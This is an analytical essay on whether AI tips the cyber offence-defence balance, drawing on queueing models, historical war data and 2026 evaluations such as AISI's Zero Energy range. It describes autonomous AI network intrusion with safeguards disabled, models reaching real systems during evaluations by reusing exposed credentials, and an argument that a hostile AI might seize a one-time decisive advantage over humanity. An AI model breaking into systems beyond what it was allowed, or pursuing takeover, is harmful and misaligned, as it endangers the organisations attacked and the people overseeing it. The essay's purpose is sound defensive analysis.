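The attacks continue until the defender has discovered and patched the flaw. Discovery takes 1/δ on average. Waiting in the queue and patching together take an average of 1/(μ − γ), because new flaws use up part of the team's capacity. If a team can patch ten flaws a month and receives eight, each flaw takes half a month on average, including the wait. If the team receives nine, an eighth more, the average doubles to a month.

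Both times vary at random, and a few flaws last much longer than average. After t months, a share e^(−δt) of flaws is still undiscovered, while the crowd around each has grown roughly in proportion to e^(κt). Multiplying the two gives e^((κ−δ)t), which shrinks over time only if δ is larger than κ. The same reasoning applies to the queue, with μ − γ in place of δ. When both rates exceed κ, the average of e^(κt) over the lifetimes of all flaws is

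g = δ/(δ − κ) × (μ − γ)/(μ − γ − κ)

If either rate is equal to κ or smaller, and κ is positive, this average is infinite. Replacing e^(κt) in the formula for D(t) with g, and t with the average lifetime of a flaw, gives the paper's main result:

expected attacks per flaw = (θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δ]

Defenders' discovery and patching must therefore each outpace the growth of the crowd of attackers, and being very fast at one does not make up for being too slow at the other. If κ is negative, because attackers leave faster than they draw in others, the average stays finite as long as the team can patch flaws faster than new ones appear.

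### Doubling the speed

Suppose four flaws appear each month and the team can patch five, so μ − γ = 1. Let δ = 1, λ = 1, θ = 0.5 and λ₀ = 0.1. The crowd then grows at κ = 0.5 a month, g = 4, and the expected number of attacks per flaw is 0.1 × (6 − 1 − 1) = 0.4.

If every rate doubles, including the arrival of new flaws, the number of attacks per flaw is still 0.4, because everything happens in half the time. But eight flaws now appear each month instead of four, so the number of attacks per month rises from 1.6 to 3.2, and an organisation's yearly losses rise too.

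Now suppose that everything doubles except patching, which rises from five flaws a month to something less than ten.

| Flaws the team can patch per month (μ) | Spare capacity (μ − γ) | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 9.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 9.01 | 1.01 | 40 |
| 9 | 1 | infinite |

Although the team in the last row patches 80% faster than it used to, a great success by most standards, its spare capacity is still one flaw a month, and the number of attackers now also grows at a rate of 1. The outcome depends on the defensive step that fails to keep up.

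If new flaws keep appearing at the old rate of four a month while everything else doubles, the team's spare capacity rises from one flaw a month to six, and expected attacks per flaw fall to 0.15. As in the 100-flaw program, the result depends heavily on how many new flaws AI-written code adds.

### When discovery becomes the bottleneck

Cosandal and colleagues illustrate their result with a system in which discovery fails to keep up. Initially, the crowd grows at 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and the spare patching capacity is 0.20. Patching is the weaker defensive step but still outpaces the crowd, and each flaw attracts 34 attacks on average. They then double the attackers' λ and λ₀ and the defenders' δ and μ. The spare patching capacity rises to 1.2 because the number of new flaws does not change. But discovery rises only to 0.50 while the crowd's growth reaches 0.55, so the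 expected number of attacks becomes infinite. Defenders would have had to speed up discovery more than 2.2-fold to keep it finite.

This outcome assumes that θ, the rate at which attackers use the flaw and leave, stays fixed. Cosandal and colleagues make this assumption to isolate the other effects. The crowd's growth rate is λ minus θ, so doubling λ alone raises it from 0.15 to 0.55, almost fourfold. If θ doubled too, the crowd would grow at only 0.30 and the expected number of attacks would fall from 34 to 6.6, so the same doubling of AI capability would help the defender.

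It is hard to say which assumption is better. AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to strike, as in the PaperCut case, which is a reason to raise θ. But in the model, an attacker who strikes faster also leaves earlier and has less time to attract others, which is why Cosandal and colleagues find that a higher θ can reduce the total number of attacks. Yet an attacker who automates the work has little reason to leave after one success, and the PaperCut attacker moved on to hundreds of other servers. The paper's example uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that equal acceleration can harm defenders, not that it will.

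The paper also covers how a defender should divide a fixed budget between discovery (δ) and patching (μ). If a unit of each costs the same, the best split is δ = μ − γ, where γ is the rate at which flaws arrive. With a budget of 0.7 and γ = 0.3, the defender should spend 0.2 on discovery and 0.5 on patching. Real costs are unlikely to be equal, but the advice to strengthen the slower step is sensible whatever the costs.

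For most organisations that step is now probably patching. Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing states that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes the same problem. The median organisation in Verizon's study faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and some programmes that pay people for reporting flaws have shut down because they could not handle the volume. AI that only finds flaws faster would add to the backlog. Slowing AI as a whole, or giving defenders a new model first, would also affect attacks and the discovery of flaws more directly than the installation of patches.

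### What an infinite average means

Each flaw suffers a finite number of attacks, but Cosandal and colleagues explain that flaws with unusually long delays may attract so many that the average over all flaws has no limit. This can happen even when most flaws cause no trouble. In the last row of the table, about 76% of flaws are patched before any attacker finds them, only slightly fewer than the 83% in the first row.

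The rest of the average comes from the rare flaws that stay open for a long time. About one flaw in 200 stays open for more than six months, and a flaw open for exactly six months is attacked 79 times on average. Flaws that stay open for six to seven months add about 0.4 attacks to the average over all flaws. Those that stay open for seven to eight months are rarer but attract more attackers, so they also add about 0.4. Each later month adds about the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

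In reality this growth would stop, because there are only so many vulnerable machines to attack. In the last row of the table, flaws that last less than a year contribute about 3.9 attacks to the average, which is roughly ten times the 0.4 in the first row but still finite. In practice, the infinite result means that a few of the worst flaws would cause most of the damage. An organisation could see a low average across hundreds of past flaws and still learn little about how much damage the next one might do.

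The model may underestimate how long flaws last. If organisations closed their remaining cases at a constant rate, and 35% were still open after four weeks, about 0.1% would still be open after six months. But Abbasi finds that 9% of cases, about 47 million, have no prospect of being closed soon. If some flaws never close, the average in the model is infinite whenever the crowd grows at all. The model's assumption that the crowd keeps growing is too pessimistic, and this matters more than the possible underestimate of how long flaws last.

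### When attackers lose interest

Attackers may move on to newer flaws, so Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which interest fades. Once the first attacker finds the flaw, each active attacker draws in others at the rate λe^(−βs), where s is the time since that first discovery and β is the speed at which interest fades. Recruitment eventually falls below the rate at which attackers leave, and the number of active attackers falls to zero. The expected number of attacks is therefore finite even if nobody ever patches the flaw.

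The number of attacks can be finite and still be large. With λ = 1 and θ = 0.5 as before, and a flaw that stays open forever, the first attacker's discovery leads to two attacks on average if interest halves every three weeks, and 26 if it halves every seven months. If AI doubles both λ and θ while interest still takes seven months to halve, the average rises from 26 to 171, because the crowd grows at twice the speed but attackers take just as long to lose interest. The result again depends on a process that AI hasn't sped up, but this time the slow process helps the attackers.

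There is little evidence on how quickly attackers lose interest in a flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 30% of Garrity's 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, and 11% for more than four years. This is consistent with the model, which counts time only from when an attacker finds the flaw, but it means that years without an attack do not prove that a flaw is safe. The PaperCut campaign provides more direct evidence, because the attacker used two Windows flaws from 2021 to take full control on networks whose owners had not installed the patches. Attackers' interest in those flaws had lasted nearly five years, much longer than most organisations would need to install a patch.

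## Has the balance been stable in the past?

In the models in the last two sections, equal progress can help either side, depending on the assumptions. History provides another kind of evidence. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2023) argues that attackers and defenders have both gone through many technological revolutions, and that if none of these upset the balance for long, it would be surprising if AI did.

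### Six centuries of war and fifty years of computing

Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. Technology improved fairly steadily throughout, so it is a poor explanation for the rate's rises and falls. No invention since 1650 has pushed the rate far outside the range of the previous 250 years.

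Tabarrok adds two shorter cases, computing and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, which gave criminals and terrorists enormous computing power. Yet viruses and ransomware endanger only a small part of the online economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online. In biology, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

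Tabarrok thinks AI will change the world a great deal, but predicts that the big changes "won't come from huge upsets to the offense-defense balance". Tabarrok expects them to look more like the industrial revolution than like small terrorist groups gaining the power to take down the internet or destroy whole countries. Tabarrok accepts that AI could cross some unknown threshold or differ from every earlier technology, but thinks anyone who believes this needs a lot of evidence.

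The two shorter cases are weak. Sequencing only reads DNA, whereas an attacker has to make a pathogen and spread it. In computing, the balance has shifted substantially at least once. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read much of the German military's encrypted traffic. By the 2010s, anyone could download free encryption software that no government was known to be able to break. People moved their banking and shopping online, which they would hardly have done without good encryption. If people put online only what they think they can protect, losses will stay moderate under many different balances between attack and defence.

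### Why a larger threat can attract more defence

Tabarrok suggests that the balance has been stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier helps them less than it seems to. The commenter Wei Dai replied that this does not apply to someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease, since that person has nothing to defend.

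*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* proposes a more general cause, based on an analogy with oil. In the early 2000s many writers predicted that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. They projected rising prices but ignored the new sources and substitutes that high prices would encourage. If oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can replace each barrel with $150 of vegetable oil pays only $50 more. The new oil price is therefore the most that any buyer has to pay for a barrel of oil or its substitute.

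The essay applies the same reasoning to new weapons. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the US Secret Service responded with an armoured car and bulletproof glass. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets, so if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any effective defence that costs less than $10 billion.

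One commenter objected that this argument assumes its conclusion, that countermeasures stay cheap relative to the threat. The essay's author replied that new weapons can still impose extra costs on defenders, but that people often greatly overestimate those costs. That seems right, but it concedes much of the objection. Suppose the navy finds a defence that costs $5 billion. It keeps its carrier, but it now spends 500,000 times as much as the attacker, so the cost ratio has shifted heavily in the attacker's favour. The equilibrium argument explains why losses might stay limited, but it doesn't show that the balance is stable.

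The argument also works only if the defender bears the loss, can afford the defence and acts in time. The Secret Service has a strong incentive to protect the president and a large budget. A company that loses its customers' data bears only part of the harm, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention.

### What deaths in war measure

Another commenter, Ben Stewart, objected that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance. Castles favoured defenders until attackers had cannons. Machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, and tanks later helped attackers. If these shifts were real, the balance can change without a trend in the death rate. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, likewise describes history as constantly shifting between offence and defence.

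*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) provides a more direct test by inferring the balance from how wars were fought. Long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents suggest that defence has the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack does. By this measure, defence had the advantage in Europe from 1648 to 1789, and attack did from 1815 to 1914. Yet wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the earlier period.

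Fearon's explanation is that a strong offence makes total defeat more likely, so a ruler who starts a war risks losing power altogether. When defence is strong, rulers can fight over border provinces in relative safety. The comparison covers only two periods, and European diplomacy also changed after Napoleon, but it shows that the number of deaths can fall as offence gets stronger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a related result with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As attack gets easier, the states first become worse off and then better off.

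Medicine also affects the death rate. *Dead Wrong?* (Fazal, 2014) argues that better care has made war less deadly but not necessarily less frequent. According to a Belfer Center summary of this research, armies historically had about three wounded for each soldier killed. If better medicine raised that to nine, an army with 1,000 casualties would have 100 dead instead of 250. Weapons could therefore have become deadlier while the death rate stayed flat, because better medicine offset their effect.

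Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled less than 1%. This could mean attack has become easier over the long run, though better transport and administration would also let states grow.

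Slayton's warning against treating cyberspace as a whole also applies to worldwide death rates, since they combine contests with different balances. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* gives the example of a country whose mountains make it expensive to invade. Taking half of it costs the attacker three times what the defender spends, but taking all of it costs only the same amount as the defender spends, because the defender has too few people to hold the whole territory. The balance therefore changes with how much territory the attacker tries to take, even though the two countries and their weapons are the same.

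Stewart does accept a narrower version of Tabarrok's claim, that changes in the balance are not the main influence on how often and how intensely countries fight. Stewart thinks this applies less to terrorists, who can use cheap weapons to do very costly damage.

### What the graph hides

Tabarrok's graph has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2 to 20 takes up as much space as a rise from 20 to 200. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives figures from a similar chart. About 150 in every 100,000 people died in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second, compared with 2 in the year 2000. These rates differ by up to a factor of 100, so it is odd to call them stable. A logarithmic scale is still reasonable for finding a long-run trend, and Cullen agrees that there isn't one.

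The data may also make the past look calmer than it was. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) explains that the figures spread each war's deaths evenly over its duration, which flattens the peaks. Conflicts with an unknown death toll count as 32 deaths each. The catalogue behind the figures is incomplete, especially for the distant past and outside Europe, and its compiler, Peter Brecke, believes it could grow by 20% or more. If the early centuries are missing the most deaths, the true rate may have fallen over time.

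Cullen also argued that the worst wars had become deadlier since 1600. Vasco Grilo replied that between the 15th and 20th centuries, the highest death rate rose from one century to the next three times and fell twice. A few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that a slight rise in the maximum is poor evidence of a trend. Cullen later described this reply as largely persuasive.

The same problem weakens Tabarrok's case, because a real change would be hard to detect. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, and 11% contained one at least as violent as 1914 to 1939. The relative peace since the Second World War would have to last until about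 2100 before it was statistically distinguishable from luck. Even if the risk never changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War would be 43% per century.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examine 565 conflicts over two thousand years and similarly conclude that the data do not show whether the risk of war has changed. Conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so six decades without one is little evidence that the risk has fallen. A new technology could therefore have changed that risk considerably without producing a detectable trend.

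### Ruin before recovery

Even if the balance between attack and defence always recovers, the period before it does can be disastrous. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay, johnburidan, credits the Mongols with a logistical advantage that lasted 60 years. Other armies eventually caught up, but too late for the cities the Mongols had conquered. Cullen similarly argues that an AI system that turned against humanity would need a decisive advantage only once, and that it might use weapons that do not threaten it, such as a poison that made the air unbreathable.

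Tabarrok could answer that many conquests had little to do with the offence-defence balance. Fearon distinguishes it from the balance of power, which changes when one side has an innovation that the other lacks. In the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank forces and had learned to use them, many analysts thought that defence had the advantage, although Germany's earlier success with tanks is often taken as proof that they favour attack. By this reasoning, a country could suffer a catastrophic defeat without any change in the offence-defence balance. For AI, the corresponding danger is that attackers gain capabilities that defenders lack, which could happen even if the balance is stable in the long run.

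Survivorship bias also makes the record look safer, because a civilisation that collapsed partway through the past six centuries could not have kept records for the whole period. Cirillo and Taleb have no data on wars among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived. They find that their results would hold even if historians had missed a third of all conflicts, but this test cannot account for a catastrophe that left nobody to record it.

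However, survivorship should hide only the most extreme events. If the balance often swung far enough to destroy civilisation, we would expect many near misses, and Cirillo and Taleb find no conflict that killed more than 19% of the world's population. But they also estimate that the true average death toll of large conflicts is roughly two to three times the recorded average, after adjusting for population growth, because the largest ones are too rare to appear in the data. Countries' restraint with nuclear weapons so far is also limited evidence, because the sample is very small. The commenter gwern points out that perhaps fewer than ten countries have been in a position to consider building bombs that would make large parts of the earth uninhabitable.

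### How long defenders take to adjust

The equilibrium argument depends most on how quickly defenders respond, and its own example of presidential security is not very reassuring. Accurate rifles had been common for decades when a gunman killed John F. Kennedy in an open car in 1963. The Secret Service adapted to the threat only after the assassination.

Computer security also caught up late. The US National Academies say companies and governments adopted connected systems in the late 1990s and early 2000s faster than they developed ways to secure them. The commenter finm suggests that the delays of calendar-bound defence might matter little until attacks speed up. According to a reply to the equilibrium essay, the balance tends to recover when threats grow slowly compared with the speed at which defenders adapt, but a large, fast shift can destroy one side before the balance recovers.

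It is therefore reasonable to expect defenders to adjust to AI eventually, and to be sceptical of forecasts that assume they will do nothing. An article in War on the Rocks notes that past attempts to predict changes in the balance often failed. The examples here suggest that adjustment could take anything from a few years to several decades. A reliable estimate would require knowing, for many technologies, when attackers first had a new weapon and when most of their targets had a working defence. More direct evidence has to come from each field, such as how fast organisations now patch software or how long it takes to develop a vaccine.

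## Is AI now shifting the balance in software security?

AI probably shifted the balance in software security towards attackers during 2026, mainly against organisations that are slow to fix their weaknesses. There is strong evidence that models have become much better at breaking into networks, but the evidence that attackers are doing more damage with them is newer and less precise. Some skilled defenders are already using the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

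### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, which a model must attack from start to finish without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

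AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the jump between models may be smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, but results from one network can't show how much the rate would vary between companies.

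The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no login credentials but in effect started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one from outside. The next version of the range will test the two abilities separately.

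Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access. The network had no cloud systems and no real users, so the models could not trick an employee into helping them. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

The $168 therefore leaves out the cost of gaining a foothold and of avoiding detection. The five months that AISI spent on the range don't measure the defender's costs, because the team had to build a whole company network as well as secure it. But even if a real attack cost a hundred times the $168, the total of $16,800 would be far less than the yearly salary of one security analyst, so the cost is unlikely to stop a serious attacker.

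Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The improvement is still large, but GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

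The NCSC also takes a middle view of Zero Energy, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It thinks the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards, but it does not think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if someone responds in time.

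### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

For most of the year, attacks did not rise in step with these capabilities. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but by September there had been no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Even then, experts had not seen exploitation grow to match the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

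Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers use software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents probe a network for weaknesses. They combine it with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The agents are faster and cheaper than people working without such tools, search more exhaustively and learn instantly from their failures.

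The two November statements are compatible, because they may describe different kinds of weakness. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved in the new attacks were novel. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. These are mistakes by the organisation running the system and do not appear in public catalogues of software flaws, so attacks can increase while the number of exploited flaws stays flat. Similar mistakes helped models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach real systems during security evaluations over the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

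The rise is weak evidence about the balance. Martin gives no figure for it, and the current tools are "noisy", so defenders may be noticing and reporting a larger share of attacks than before. More attackers can also cause more break-ins without changing the cost ratio, as in the earlier example of the ten gangs.

The NCSC's reporting on costs is more informative. If AI makes it cheaper to find familiar mistakes, and organisations spend no more on fixing them, attacking becomes cheaper relative to defending. The NCSC also thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so the shift mostly affects organisations that neglect that practice. However, it warns that future tools may be harder to detect if their makers prioritise stealth.

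### Twice as many flaws

Horne observed that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

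If the share of flaws that are exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number exploited more than doubled, from less than 700 in 2025, when the total was below 50,000, to 1,400 out of 100,000. If attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws, the share would have fallen by more than half, so a constant share would mean that they have kept up with discovery.

The number may not have doubled. Garrity's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication had not grown by June, so most of any growth must have come later in the year. The 1.4% may also be an average over many years of flaws, in which case it would respond slowly to changes in 2026. But for half of the flaws in Garrity's data, the first known attack came after more than 80 days. Attackers may not yet have used some of the flaws published in the autumn, so the eventual share for 2026 could be higher.

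Even if the number has only doubled, defenders with fixed capacity are more than twice as exposed. Suppose 500 of the flaws recorded in 2025 affected a company, and attackers exploited seven of them. The company could fix 250 in time but could not tell which ones attackers would choose, so it left 3.5 exploited flaws open on average. In 2026 it faces 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploit 14. It can still fix only 250, so it leaves 10.5 open on average, three times as many. If it could tell in advance which 14 attackers would exploit, it could fix them all. Predicting more accurately which flaws attackers will use may therefore help such a company more than finding additional flaws.

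The count of exploited flaws is also a poor guide to how much harm each one causes. The PaperCut attacker reached 395 organisations with a handful of flaws, whereas an emergency in October 2026 over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, caused far less damage than many people expected. Security researchers had found the PHP flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

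Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The PHP project released emergency patches on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

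AI helped defenders find the flaws first, but they lost much of that advantage through the leak. Attackers had a working method within five days, so the alarm was justified. It is unclear whether fast patching, the temporary restrictions or a lack of interest among attackers prevented worse. Defenders still had to patch in a hurry and, in some cases, turn visitors away. Statistics on break-ins would not include this work and disruption, but any measure of the burden on defenders should.

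### Why attackers can use AI sooner

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explains why attackers may benefit from AI first. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or does not. The agent can try something, see the result and try again, which automated tools do well.

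Defence often lacks such a signal, because a quiet month could mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Defenders also risk more from mistakes, since a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the systems it should protect, while a failed attack usually leaves the attacker no worse off. Martin reports that Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. This limits much of defence to the pace of human decisions, even when an AI could propose the right action in seconds. The NCSC has published a framework to help organisations decide what to automate, based on an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

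The argument is convincing for organisations that run live networks but weaker for companies that write software, because these companies can test repairs on a copy of the program. If an exploit stops working after a repair and the program still passes its tests, the developer has a fairly clear sign that the repair worked and has put no customer at risk. This may be one reason software makers have quickly increased their output of patches while the organisations that install them have not kept up.

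Failure also harms some attackers more than others. A ransomware gang can move on to the next company, but a spy who is detected may lose access that took months to obtain. The noisy tools that the NCSC describes would suit the gang much better.

### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* provides the main experimental evidence against an AI advantage for attackers. It reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security competitions. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's network address. Teams lost points if their services went down.

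| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any patch counted as a success. Their lead disappeared once they also had to keep services running, because 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost some availability, whether from the patch or for another reason. Eleven of the 23 matches had a winner. Teams won three of these by capturing the opponent's data and eight on uptime, which fits Chismon's point that defenders can do themselves a lot of harm.

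The experiment had only 46 teams, so it could easily have missed a large difference. Attackers succeeded in 28.3% of cases and defenders met the strictest standard in 15.2%, a gap of 13 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers' favour.

The two rates also do not measure who won, because a defender who patched nothing counts as a failure even if nobody got in. Of the 46 attacks, 33 failed to gain access, so the defending side did well by that simpler measure, though sometimes only because the attacking agent was weak.

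The contests are a poor guide to the balance at the end of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the matches lasted only 15 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for Zero Energy. The defenders also knew an attack was coming and could change anything on the machine without asking permission, which few real organisations can do. Still, the experiment included active defenders, which AISI's test did not. A larger version with current models, longer matches and human approval for defensive changes would give much better evidence about the present balance.

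### Organisations that lag behind

The defenders in those matches had little in common with what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and struggle to follow even established good practice. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Trailing-edge firms tend to increase their spending sharply only after an attack.

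This neglect used to be a tolerable risk because skilled attackers were scarce. Murphy and Stone attribute the scarcity partly to well-paid, lawful jobs for people with the same skills, and think the threat of prison also deterred attacks.

When attacks become cheaper, firms that were safe because they were small can become worth attacking, even if their own systems haven't changed. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and uses $5,000 worth of a criminal's time. Only firms that would pay a ransom of more than $50,000 are then worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, which is close to the median in AISI's test, the threshold falls to $2,000, which nearly every business could pay.

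AI may also weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as reused code or a distinctive way of designing exploits. An attack that an AI assembles from scratch could contain fewer traces of these habits.

Well-resourced defenders, by contrast, can find their own mistakes with roughly the same tools as attackers and then fix them. AISI used several advanced models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several problems, including one in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had overlooked in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that the developers fixed it before release.

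For these organisations, the short-run effect of AI is hard to judge. They face more flaws and have less time to respond, but they can also search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. Since Zero Energy, the NCSC has asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A company with engineers on duty around the clock has some chance of doing so, but a firm that takes weeks to install patches has almost none. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers their old weaknesses. For organisations that lag, the balance has very probably already moved towards attackers.

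### What the longer run depends on

Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. Besides the 18 arguments mentioned earlier, Lohn considers 48 propositions about what makes cyber conflict distinctive and identifies 44 ways AI is likely to matter. In a CSET summary, Lohn names two conditions under which defenders would gain more than attackers. AI must reliably do the tasks that currently overwhelm defenders, and defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and attack methods.

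If both conditions hold, defenders can use their control over the network's design to slow attackers down. They can divide it into separate zones, require a new login at each boundary and watch for unusual behaviour. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. An attacker who needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median in Zero Energy, has about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, that chance rises to about 20%, and at the 5.3 hours of the fastest run it is 57%. To reduce the 15.4-hour attacker's chance to 1%, defenders would have to raise the hourly detection rate to about 25% or make the attack take nearly three times as long. AI could help with both, but not if alarms go unread over a weekend.

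Lohn also warns that defenders could waste this advantage in several ways. AI will create more software, and more complex software, for defenders to protect. AI components have weaknesses of their own, and an AI system that holds too much information or control becomes an attractive target. An organisation that removes its manual controls may find it harder to keep operating during an attack.

In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Withers is more worried about attackers. Withers accepts that automated tools have so far helped defenders on balance, but identifies three developments that could reverse this. One is the growing cost of running the most capable models. Suppose a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per system. A company with 500 systems must spend $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker can pick the ten most promising for $10,000. The price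 matters as well as the ratio, because if a search cost $10, the company would still have to spend fifty times as much as the attacker, but it could afford to check everything for $5,000.

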